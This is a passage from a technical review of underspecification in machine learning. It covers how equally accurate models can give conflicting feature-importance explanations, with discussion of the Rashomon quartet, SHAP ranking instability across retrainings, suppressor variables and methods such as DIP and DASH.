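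$$\min(p,\,1-p) \le \tfrac12.$$

For at least one factory, the procedure is no better than a coin toss. The argument holds for every $n$, so more records of the same kind don't help.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for predicting the effects of interventions. It distinguishes situations that have not yet occurred in the data from situations that cannot occur under the conditions in which the data were collected. More data helps only with the first kind. If all 12 strings in D2 were equally common, eight random draws would miss the four extra strings about 4% of the time, and 20 draws would miss them about 0.03% of the time. In the two factories those strings never occur, so even a million records would contain only the strings in D1.

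### Information that can settle the question

An engineer who knows that column 3 records the shift can answer the question without any data. Someone without that knowledge could run an experiment, such as giving the night shift good metal. Column 2 would then be 0 while column 3 was 1 in factory B, but the columns would still match in factory A.

Khanzadeh and colleagues describe a way to choose such experiments. An analyst lists the candidate models that fit the data, tries an intervention on which they disagree, discards those that predicted the result incorrectly, and repeats until the remaining candidates agree on every allowed intervention. For the three one-bit rules in D1, two trials are always enough. The analyst changes bit 2 of 11111 and, if the label stays positive, changes bit 3 instead.

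They applied the method to neural networks that read images of three colored digits, in which ink color correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' outputs differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as color-based labels differed from shape-based ones. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to.

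The guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates. Suppose bit 5 determines the label, but an analyst considers only bits 2 and 3. Changing bit 2 has no effect, so the analyst wrongly concludes that bit 3 is responsible. Such failures can go unnoticed. When Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks that bypassed a unit every candidate relied on, 20 random checks exposed 69% of the resulting false certificates.

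Finding cases in which the features differ is not always enough. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that match the label 75% and 85% of the time. The features differ from each other in about a third of cases. The data come in equal parts from two environments, but nobody has recorded which case came from which. Two different processes would produce exactly the same pooled data:

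| | $X_1$ matches the label | $X_2$ matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Process with $X_1$ stable | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Process with $X_2$ stable | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |

Splitting the data by environment would show which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues prove that if the environments are unknown, an analyst cannot in general identify the stable features without adding assumptions.

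Some methods appear to do it anyway because they have a built-in assumption. Lin and colleagues tested one that guesses the environments from the data. On colored digits whose shape was stably related to the label, it reached 67% accuracy after the correlations changed. When they made color the stable feature instead, its accuracy fell to 18%. A method given the true environments scored 66% in the first test and 85% in the second. They also show that a time stamp or a location can sometimes replace the environment labels.

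### Underspecified pipelines

A model trained on D1 could use any of the three bits, and its accuracy on similar strings would not show which. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues study this problem, called underspecification, in whole pipelines, from data to trained model. They point out that developers often treat the models a pipeline can return as equivalent because they do equally well on held-out data from the training domain.

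One of their examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the duration of infection $D$. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, much as the duplicate columns determined only the sum of two coefficients. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ days and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ days, yet the first epidemic would eventually infect about 94% of the population and the second about 51%. Later case counts would distinguish the two.

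D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic risk scores from different selections of nearly collinear genetic variants. The choice of variants had seemed arbitrary, but some scores transferred to new populations better than others.

They recommend stress tests, which check a model on particular subgroups, on data from a different distribution or on deliberately modified inputs. To design such a test, someone has to know which changes matter.

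### Measuring the spread of explanations

Hinns and colleagues propose a check that needs no such knowledge. They train many models with the same pipeline, keep those above an accuracy threshold, and compare their explanations. For each model, they add up the SHAP values of every feature over the dataset and rank the features by the totals. They then compare rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The average over all pairs of $K$ models is

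$$T = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \tau_{ij}.$$

$T$ is 1 when all the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Hinns and colleagues interpret a low $T$ as a sign of underspecification.

They tested the idea on four public datasets covering strings, house prices, abalone and mushrooms. At each sample size they trained 100 random forests, and they repeated the experiment 10 times. Accuracy and agreement between explanations both rose with the amount of data and then leveled off. They concluded that beyond some point, more samples do not reduce underspecification.

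They also assembled 3,937 daily records of COVID-19 from 12 regions of the United Kingdom. The task was to predict from case numbers and control measures whether the epidemic was growing. Agreement and accuracy both rose as the samples grew from 100 to 3,500 records. *Quantifying Underspecification in Machine Learning with Explainable AI* (Hinns, 2022) later analysed similar data and found that the two most important features were strict controls on cafes and restaurants and strict controls on pubs and bars. Britain closed all of these on the same day in March 2020. While the two controls change together, a model can use either to predict whether the epidemic is growing, but a government deciding which to lift needs to know their separate effects.

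The rise in agreement is consistent with the step from D1 to D2, where new cases eliminate some of the rules. The plateau is harder to interpret because it could come from features that never separate, randomness in training the forests, or the measure itself. The published formula adds positive and negative SHAP values, so a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others can have a total near zero.

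Hinns's later study avoids this cancellation by comparing explanations one case at a time. As the training sets grew, agreement measured by Kendall's $\tau$ rose with accuracy on three of six classification datasets, was weakly related to accuracy on one, and fell on the breast cancer and mushroom datasets. Hinns blames the mixed results on the use of rankings, which can change a lot when many features have nearly equal scores. Cosine similarity, which takes the sizes of the scores into account, rose with accuracy on all six. On the mushroom data it kept rising after accuracy had reached 100%, so it reflected differences between models that accuracy could not show.

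Retraining may also miss many of the models that fit the data. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a search for accurate neural networks with different explanations. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, the search found three networks that had no important genes in common with the networks from ten ordinary training runs.

### Which part of an image pipeline matters most

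In *A Framework for Identifying Underspecification in Image Classification Pipeline Using Post-Hoc Analyzer*, Parajuli and Racharak (2025) asked which training choices change explanations the most. Their three datasets were handwritten digits, photographs of ten kinds of object, and photographs of cats and dogs. For each dataset, they varied one component at a time, comparing four feature extractors (the part of the network that turns an image into a numerical description), four optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the network's weights) and ten random seeds. Within each comparison of extractors or optimizers, test accuracies differed by about one percentage point at most.

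They explained the predictions with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an image. They reduced each explanation to a mask of important regions and measured the distance between masks by how little they overlapped. Two 100-pixel masks that share 50 pixels have a distance of 0.5. Changing the feature extractor produced the largest average distance for all three datasets and both explanation methods. Changing the optimizer or the seed had a smaller effect.

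These distances don't show how the networks would behave on new kinds of images, because Parajuli and Racharak did not test that. Some of the variation may also be harmless. If one network uses a dog's ears and another its muzzle, their masks may not overlap, but both networks are using parts of the dog. LIME is also random, as Parajuli and Racharak acknowledge, so two explanations of the same network can differ slightly.

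### When varying explanations are a bad sign

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, see unstable explanations as a reason for concern about medical AI. They retrained neural networks with different seeds, dropout rates or orderings of the training data, and found that explanations were only about 33% consistent on average. For support vector machines, an older type of classifier, consistency reached 94%. Watson and colleagues suggest that the networks may be relying on spurious correlations.

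The two factories show why this doesn't follow. Suppose every retrained model ranks bits 2, 3 and 5 above bits 1 and 4, but orders the bits within each group at random. Of the ten pairs of bits, any two models always order six the same way and order the other four the same way half the time, so $T$ is about 0.6. $T$ is the same in factory A, where the disagreement is harmless, and in factory B, where it is a warning. More data of the same kind would not change $T$ in either factory.

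Caraker and colleagues find that the ranking of two collinear features flips in up to half of all retrainings, and they prove that such reversals are unavoidable. For true duplicates, the sensible response is to average over many models and report a tie.

Stable explanations can be just as misleading. Ridge regression gives bits 2, 3 and 5 equal weight every time it is retrained on D1, so its explanation would stay the same. Used as a classifier, it would follow the majority of the three bits. If shift and machine in factory B later became random, both would indicate the wrong class for about a quarter of parts, and every model retrained on D1 would misclassify those parts. Like ridge regression, support vector machines are stable because their training problem has essentially one best solution. Neural networks can also agree because they all learn the same shortcut, as bird classifiers do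 when they rely on the background.

Explanations that vary between models still help an analyst decide what to test. If some models trained on D1 use bit 2 and others use bit 3, the analyst knows to look for strings in which those two bits differ. One labeled example, such as 10111, would rule out both bits 3 and 5.

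## Four models with equal error and different explanations

Features do not have to be copies of one another for equally accurate models to disagree about them. Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Performance is not enough*, built a small dataset to demonstrate this and named the result the Rashomon quartet. The data have three features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The outcome is

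$$y = \sin\left(\frac{3x_1 + x_2}{5}\right) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of one third. The equation does not contain $x_3$, which predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Biecek and colleagues trained four types of model on these data. On a separate test set, each explained 72.9% of the variance in the outcome ($R^2 = 0.729$) and had a typical error of 0.354. To see how each model used a feature, they set that feature to the same value in every case, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for other values. The resulting curve is a partial dependence profile.

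| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Most important | Less than a third of $x_1$'s coefficient | Slightly negative, not statistically significant |
| Decision tree | The only feature used | Unused | Unused |
| Random forest | About twice as important as $x_2$ or $x_3$ | Positive effect | Positive effect, similar to $x_2$ |
| Neural network | As important as $x_2$ | As important as $x_1$ | Effect changes direction |

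The known equation determines the highest $R^2$ a model can reach with each set of features. With all three, it is 0.761, and the remaining variance is noise. With $x_1$ alone it is 0.751, with $x_2$ alone 0.668 and with $x_3$ alone 0.629. Adding $x_2$ to $x_1$ therefore raises the maximum by only 0.01, and a model can lose more than that by getting the shape of the curve slightly wrong. So accuracy is weak evidence of which features a model uses.

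### Why the four models differ

Linear regression comes closest to the equation's weights. With unlimited data its coefficients would be 0.44, 0.15 and 0, so the small negative coefficient on $x_3$ is sampling error. Correlation makes such errors larger. For each feature, the other two predict 85% of its variance, which makes the coefficients' standard errors 2.6 times as large as they would be if the features were uncorrelated.

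$x_1$ repeatedly gave the best split in the decision tree. Biecek and colleagues also limited the tree to three levels, and it reached that limit before a split on $x_2$ could become useful.

The forest is more restricted in which features it can use. Biecek and colleagues used R's random forest software with its default number of candidate features. With three features, that default is one, so each split can use only a single feature drawn at random. About a third of the splits therefore had to use $x_3$ even though a better feature existed.

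The neural network can fit almost any smooth function, and Biecek and colleagues fixed the random seed to get this one. Part of the odd curve for $x_3$ may also come from the plotting method. A partial dependence profile sets $x_3$ to 2 even when $x_1$ is −2. In the data, the difference between the two features has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a gap of 4 would almost never occur. The network's output there is an extrapolation. Biecek and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of plot handle correlated features better.

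They also had to search for such a close tie, tuning the equation by hand and then trying about a thousand random seeds for the training data until the errors matched to the third decimal place. Near-ties are much easier to find and don't require correlated features. In a second example with only one feature, the best straight line ($1.27x$) and the best step function (0.73 with the sign of $x$) have exactly the same error. At $x = 0.1$, the line predicts 0.13 and the step function predicts 0.73, so the same feature gets very different amounts of credit.

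### Correlated but not interchangeable

The three features in the quartet are not interchangeable, because swapping any two would change their relationship to the outcome. Deleting $x_1$ and retraining lowers the highest possible $R^2$ from 0.761 to 0.689. Deleting $x_2$ instead lowers it to 0.753, and deleting $x_3$ leaves it unchanged.

$x_3$ is therefore useful only to a model that lacks the other features. It is also spurious if its correlation with $x_1$ and $x_2$ could change. If $x_3$ became independent of them in a new setting, the forest's predictions would get worse, while the tree's use of $x_1$ would be unaffected.

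Here an analyst can find out which feature matters from ordinary labeled data, because the features differ a little in almost every row. No amount of data could show this if the columns were identical. The analyst needs enough rows and a model flexible enough to fit the curve, but not data from a second environment.

### Features that help without predicting the outcome

A bystander predicts the outcome but adds nothing to a good model. A suppressor variable does the reverse: it has no association with the outcome, but a good model needs it. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a simple example. The outcome is a signal $s$, and the features are

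$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $d$ is a disturbance unrelated to $s$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. Its weights are 1 and −1, which suggests that the features matter equally, although $x_2$ alone reveals nothing about $s$.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a medical equivalent, a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A patient's sex may not predict the disease, but a model given this information can subtract the right baseline from the marker.

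Many attribution methods give suppressors credit. For linear models, several gradient-based methods return the weights, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that permutation importance can also credit suppressors. If $s$ and $d$ both have variance 1, permuting $x_2$ in the example raises the squared error from 0 to 2.

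Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in 2014. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

$$a_j = \operatorname{Cov}(x_j, f(x)).$$

In the example, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear models by applying it to a linear approximation around one case. This requires representative training data. On artificial images with known relevant pixels, their method assigned less importance to irrelevant pixels than the alternatives did.

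However, the score that removes credit from a suppressor also gives the bystander $x_3$ almost as much credit as $x_1$, because it measures association regardless of whether the model uses the feature. For the sum $3x_1 + x_2$ in the quartet's equation, the covariances with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 3.9, 3.7 and 3.6.

Gjølbye and colleagues call it a false positive when an explanation gives credit to a suppressor. That is fair if a doctor wants to find the source of epileptic seizures and the explanation highlights a noise sensor over a healthy part of the brain. But if an engineer trusted a score of zero and unplugged the sensor, the model's predictions would get worse. In the two-feature example, even a model retrained without $x_2$ would have a squared error of ½ instead of 0.

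### Does the type of model determine the explanation?

Each type of model in the quartet has a different explanation. Thackshanaramana argues that this is the general rule, based on the 24-dataset study that included the COMPAS example. The study compared three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and logistic regression. It kept only the cases for which all five models predicted the same class, 68.3% on average, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs. Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5.

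Agreement was higher between similar models. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In a dataset for predicting income, XGBoost consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression gave more importance to education, sex and age. An auditor checking these rankings for sex discrimination might flag only the logistic regression, even though XGBoost could be using sex through "relationship", which includes the categories "husband" and "wife".

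But model type only partly explains the disagreement. When Thackshanaramana added neural networks in a further experiment, 34.4% of comparisons between two networks fell below 0.5, compared with 10.0% for two tree-based models and between 40% and 49% for models of different types.

Thackshanaramana relies most on a controlled experiment with identical training data. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had perfectly correlated explanations, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.37. The seed comparison was meant to rule out randomness in training as a cause. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which do not sample rows or columns, so changing the seed normally produces the same model. The perfect correlation comes from comparing a model with itself. The study also used different SHAP algorithms for XGBoost and logistic regression, which may explain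 some of the disagreement between them.

### Equal predictions do not guarantee equal Shapley values

Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that tree-based models with equal predictions will agree on explanations once they have enough data. According to the proof, both models approach the same ideal function as the data grow, and their Shapley values must become equal too because these depend only on the function and the distribution of the features.

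One problem is that "equal predictions" here means the same predicted class. A model that gives a defendant a 51% risk of reoffending and one that gives 99% both predict reoffending. But Shapley values add up to the difference between a model's output and its average output, so if the two models have similar averages, their Shapley values cannot all be equal.

A more basic problem is that predictions determine a function only where there are data. If one tree splits on the first of two identical columns and another tree splits on the second, they agree on every case, however many there are. The trees have the same conditional Shapley values but different marginal ones, which credit whichever column the tree splits on. Thackshanaramana's proof conflates the two kinds of value. Its formula for linear models starts with a conditional expectation and then replaces it with a marginal one, which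 is generally valid only when the features are independent.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, make the same point about models that agree on real data but differ on other inputs. They argue that these differences should not affect how researchers judge an explanation, although many explanation methods are sensitive to them.

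In the quartet, every combination of values is possible, so unlimited data would eventually determine the function everywhere. That could take a very long time, because $x_1$ and $x_3$ differ by more than 2 in only about one real case in 130,000. If a method draws the two features independently, they differ by that much in 16% of the inputs it creates. Marginal Shapley values can therefore depend heavily on a part of the function that the training data barely constrain.

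### Disagreement caused by interactions

Correlation alone can make explanations differ between models of different types. The duplicate columns are therefore a counterexample to Thackshanaramana's theorem, which states that the gap between trees and linear models comes from interactions and disappears without them. Ridge regression and a boosted model could divide the credit between the duplicate columns differently without any interaction.

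Interactions alone can make explanation methods disagree. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, illustrate this with a model that works like a switch. It returns $u$ when $z \ge 0$ and $w$ when $z < 0$, and all three features are independent and evenly distributed between −1 and 1. With $\operatorname{sign}(z)$ equal to 1 or −1, the model can be written as

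$$f = \frac{u + w}{2} + \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\frac{u - w}{2}.$$

The first term contains the separate effects of $u$ and $w$, and the second contains the interactions with $z$. The importance scores below use Laberge and colleagues' definitions, each of which is based on an average squared effect.

| Feature | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.167 |
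| $w$ | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.167 |
| $z$ | 0 | 0.042 | 0.167 |

Partial dependence gives the switch $z$ no importance, because the average output is zero whether $z$ is positive or negative. Permutation importance counts the whole interaction for each feature involved, so it ranks all three equally. SHAP divides the interaction among those features. Laberge and colleagues prove that these three methods, when they fill in missing features independently, can disagree only if the model has interactions.

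Their remedy is to divide the data into regions where the interactions are weak and explain the model separately in each. For the switch, their algorithm splits the data near $z = 0$. All three methods then agree that only $u$ matters on one side and only $w$ on the other.

A forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals showed a similar pattern. Permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. The feature mattered mainly because it changed the effect of the hour, since rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Splitting the data by working day removed much of the disagreement among the three methods.

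Smaller regions also tend to produce smaller scores, which automatically reduces disagreement. Laberge and colleagues checked for this by comparing their regions with those from an ordinary regression tree. The ordinary tree shrank the scores more but reduced disagreement less, so smaller scores alone don't explain the improvement.

Herbinger and colleagues applied the same approach to correlation. They looked for regions of the bicycle data in which permutation importance agreed with a conditional version that accounts for correlations. With three levels of splits, only 2–5% of the original disagreement remained, because the features were almost uncorrelated within each region. An analyst can learn whether interactions or correlations cause a conflict by seeing which kind of split removes it. But splitting the data only reconciles explanations of the same model. In every region of the quartet's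 data, the tree would still not use $x_3$, while the forest still could.

### Separating interaction from dependence

Interactions and correlations can also hide each other in a single importance score. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, propose a way to separate them, which they call DIP. They define the predictive power of a set of features, $v(S)$, as the variance in the outcome that an ideal model could explain with those features. For two features, they write the ideal model as

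$$f(X_1, X_2) = g_1(X_1) + g_2(X_2) + h(X_1, X_2),$$

where $g_1 + g_2$ is the best approximation without interactions and $h$ is what remains. The joint predictive power is then

$$v(1,2) = v(1) + v(2) + \operatorname{Var}(h) - D,$$

$$D = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g_1 \mid X_2]\bigr) + \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g_2 \mid X_1]\bigr) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(g_1, g_2).$$

$\operatorname{Var}(h)$ is the gain from interaction, and $D$ is the effect of dependence. The first two terms of $D$ measure how well each feature predicts the other's contribution. The covariance shows whether the contributions tend to reinforce or offset each other.

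In one of their examples, a student gets four exam points for doing the homework and four for studying at least ten hours. Half of the students do each, and 75% do both or neither. Each feature alone explains 9 units of variance, but together they explain only 12. The features do not interact, and $D = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6$, so $9 + 9 - 6 = 12$. Deleting either feature and retraining would reduce the explained variance by only 3, from 12 to 9.

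Now suppose a student gets eight points for doing one or both. The separate effects are unchanged, but an interaction with a variance of 3 raises the joint predictive power to 15.

A negative covariance can produce a suppressor. In another example, homework adds four points and a review session adds two, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone explains no variance, because the session's benefit exactly offsets the points attendees lose on average by doing less homework. Homework alone explains a variance of 2.25, and the two together explain 3.

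Correlation and interaction need to be separated because their effects can cancel. König and colleagues construct two datasets in which two features each explain half the variance and together explain all of it. The features in the first dataset are uncorrelated and don't interact, while those in the second do both, with equal and opposite effects. Deleting features and retraining would give the same scores on both datasets.

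When DIP is applied to the quartet with $x_3$ as one group and $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the other, it attributes all of $x_3$'s predictive power to its ability to predict the other group's contribution. The ideal model gives $x_3$ no effect of its own, so $h$ and the covariance are both zero. DIP cannot separate the effects of identical columns, because any division of the effect between $g_1$ and $g_2$ would fit equally well.

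König and colleagues also analyzed a dataset of wine quality. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own, but it had almost no importance when they deleted it and retrained the model, because it shared most of its information with volatile acidity. Residual sugar had a high score because sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so each is more useful when the model also has the other. The method needs labeled data and three additional model fits for each pair of groups.

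### Giving correlated features shared credit

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) argue in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that deleting a feature and retraining tests whether a model could do without it, which is a question of feature selection. Someone interpreting a model may instead want to know which features carry the information, even if several carry the same information. The paper's method converts the correlated features into independent hidden variables and measures the importance of each. It then assigns that importance to the original features according to how strongly they vary with the hidden variables.

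Du and colleagues show that each of two identical columns can get credit for all the variance the pair explains, whereas retraining gives each a score of zero. They warn that a high score does not mean a feature is indispensable.

One version of the method reproduces a classical way of dividing $R^2$ among features when the features are normally distributed and the outcome is linear. For the sum $3x_1 + x_2$ with the quartet's correlations, that version gives 39.5% of the credit to $x_1$, 31.8% to $x_2$ and 28.7% to $x_3$. The feature $x_3$ is not in the sum, yet it gets nearly as much credit as $x_2$.

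The result also depends on the choice of hidden variables. Applying the classical formula to two identical columns gives each half the credit instead of all of it. Du and colleagues accept this dependence and describe their method as a family of scores, so users have to report which version they chose.

DIP and disentangled feature importance both describe how the features relate to the outcome in the population. With ideal estimates, each would give the same result for all four of the quartet's models. That suits a scientist studying the data, but a company that had deployed the forest would still need a marginal score or a permutation test to discover that the forest's predictions depend on $x_3$.

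## Retraining the same model on 77 public datasets

The models in the quartet were of different types, but explanations can also change when an analyst retrains one type of model on the same data with a new random seed. Caraker and colleagues tried this on 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 52 of them (68%).

For each dataset they trained 20 XGBoost models, with each tree using a random 80% of the rows and 80% of the columns. They scored each feature by its average absolute SHAP value, then compared the scores of every two features with a correlation stronger than 0.5. A pair's flip rate is the share of models that rank it in the less common order, so it can't exceed 50%. If 14 models rank income above debt and six rank it below, the flip rate is 30%. A dataset counts as unstable if at least one pair has a flip rate above 10%, which means at least three of the 20 models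 rank that pair in the less common order.

Twenty models are too few to detect a rare order reliably. If the less common order has a true probability of 10%, it will appear in three or more models only 32% of the time. The chance rises to 60% if the true probability is 15% and to 97% if it is 30%. Caraker and colleagues therefore treat 68% as a lower bound and put the likely figure at 75–85%.

Chance can also inflate the count of unstable datasets, because one pair is enough to make a dataset unstable. A pair with a true flip rate of only 5% produces three dissenting models 7.5% of the time. With 20 such pairs that varied independently, at least one would reach that threshold in 79% of surveys. This may partly explain why the unstable share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. The survey is good evidence that most datasets contain some pair whose order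 depends on the seed, but much weaker evidence of how many pairs are affected.

### Similar importance matters as well as correlation

The Wisconsin breast cancer data contain 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 tumors. Two of these measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", describe the largest nuclei in a sample and have a correlation of 0.98. Their flip rate across 50 XGBoost models was 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Published studies have nevertheless ranked these two features using a single model.

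Mean area and mean concave points are also strongly correlated (0.82), but their flip rate was only 2%, because one is clearly more important than the other. Similarly, in loan records from LendingClub, an applicant's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their ranking was stable because age scored about three times as high.

Some of the instability on the breast cancer data came not from retraining but from giving each model its own split into training and test data. When Caraker and colleagues used the same split for every model, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. When they turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings. Their sample program has the same flaw as Thackshanaramana's seed comparison. It leaves XGBoost at its default settings, so it would train the same model 25 times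 and report perfect stability.

Where the instability is real, it can affect people directly. A simulated lending system with five correlated kinds of income rejected 6,602 applicants. For 43% of them, the main reason for the rejection depended on which of 25 models supplied the explanation.

### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Caraker and colleagues prove that no choice of ranking can remove the problem. They define three properties:

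- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

Suppose model $f$ gives $j$ a higher attribution than $k$, and model $f'$ does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first. If it puts $j$ first, stability requires the same order for $f'$, but faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k$ first. Putting $k$ first leads to the same contradiction with $f$.

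The usual solution is to give up completeness and report a tie. But a tie isn't faithful under the definition above either, since a faithful ranking for $f$ must put $j$ first. Caraker and colleagues recommend ties under a weaker definition, in which a ranking is unfaithful only if it puts features in the opposite order from the model. A tie meets this definition because it doesn't put either feature first.

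The theorem was checked in the proof assistant Lean, and it assumes only that two models that disagree exist. The proof doesn't involve correlation, which matters only for when two equally good models will disagree.

### Swapping two symmetric features

One answer comes from interchangeable features. Let $f$ be any model, and let $f'$ be the same model with its first two inputs exchanged, so that $f'(x_1, x_2) = f(x_2, x_1)$. Since swapping interchangeable features doesn't change the joint distribution,

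$$\mathbb{E}\,L\bigl(f(X_2, X_1), Y\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\,L\bigl(f(X_1, X_2), Y\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the loss. The two models have exactly the same average error, but their attributions have changed places. For example, $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$ becomes $0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$. If the training procedure has no preference for either column, it is as likely to return one model as the other, so each order should appear in half of all retrainings.

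This result requires a model that scores the two features unequally. Ridge regression with plenty of data gives them equal weights, so swapping the weights changes nothing. The result also requires symmetry, which is a stronger condition than correlation. Caraker and colleagues sometimes state the result for any correlation above zero, but the stable LendingClub pair in their paper is a counterexample.

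### How unequal the scores become

A coin toss between nearly equal scores would matter less than one between very unequal scores. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio between the two. Suppose two features have correlation $\rho$ and the first tree splits on one of them. That feature absorbs the signal they share, which leaves the other with a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of its variance. The paper assumes that the $T$ trees then divide their splits in the same proportion:

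$$n_{\text{first}} = \frac{T}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad n_{\text{second}} = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}.$$

If attributions are proportional to the number of splits, the first feature's score is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the second's. They compared this with the split counts of XGBoost models trained on simulated data:

| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
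| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The formula is too low for weak correlations and far too high for strong ones, so it isn't a bound in either direction. It is too high for strong correlations mainly because one split captures only part of a feature's signal. For a normally distributed feature, the best single split captures $2/\pi$ of the variance, or about 64%, and later trees can use either feature to recover the rest. Replacing $\rho^2$ with $0.6\rho^2$ gives a ratio of 2.18 at a correlation of 0.95, close to the measured 2.16 for trees with one split. But this corrected ratio never goes above 2.5, even for identical columns, whereas the original goes to infinity. The Lean proof confirms that the original ratio follows from the assumed split counts,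 but not that XGBoost produces those counts.

The paper also overstates its claim that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, which would make the ratio infinite for any correlation above zero. The lasso can do this when the columns are identical, or when one feature adds nothing to the other. But if the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, the correlation is 0.9 and the penalty is $0.2(|b_1| + |b_2|)$, then with unlimited data the lasso keeps both features and gives each a coefficient of 0.95.

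In a random forest, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The order of two symmetric features is still arbitrary, but their scores are so close that a reader who sees the scores will be less misled than one who sees only the ranks.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend a method called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). An analyst trains $M$ models with different seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages those scores across the models. The deployed model and its predictions stay the same. The averaged score has $1/M$ the variance of a single model's score.

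In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate was 18.7% for single models and 3.7% for averages of 25 models. Recalculating SHAP values for the same model on resampled data didn't help (18.8%), because the instability came from the models.

Averaging does not by itself produce ties. If two features are exactly symmetric, the average of 1,000 models is still equally likely to favor either one, though by a smaller margin. The proof that DASH gives exact ties assumes a balanced set of models, in which each feature dominates equally often. The recommended set of 25 models can't be balanced for a pair of features because 25 is odd.

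In practice, therefore, the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. The paper uses a Z-test. For each model, take the difference between the two features' scores. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation across models, then

$$Z = \frac{|\bar\Delta|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}.$$

When $Z$ is below 1.96, the data do not show which feature has the higher average score, and the analyst reports a tie.

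A pair that passes the test can still be unreliable in a single model. If $Z$ is 1.96 with 25 models, the average difference is only 0.39 standard deviations. Caraker and colleagues put the flip rate of such a pair at no more than about 2.5%, but their own formula, $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, gives 35%. The test establishes the order of the averages, but a customer whose explanation comes from one model may well see the opposite order.

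### How many models are enough

For two features with a true difference $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, keeping the chance of a reversed average below 5% requires

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

A difference of half a standard deviation requires 11 models. Caraker and colleagues also prove that any method must train a number of models at least proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ to certify a ranking, so a better test would not need many fewer models.

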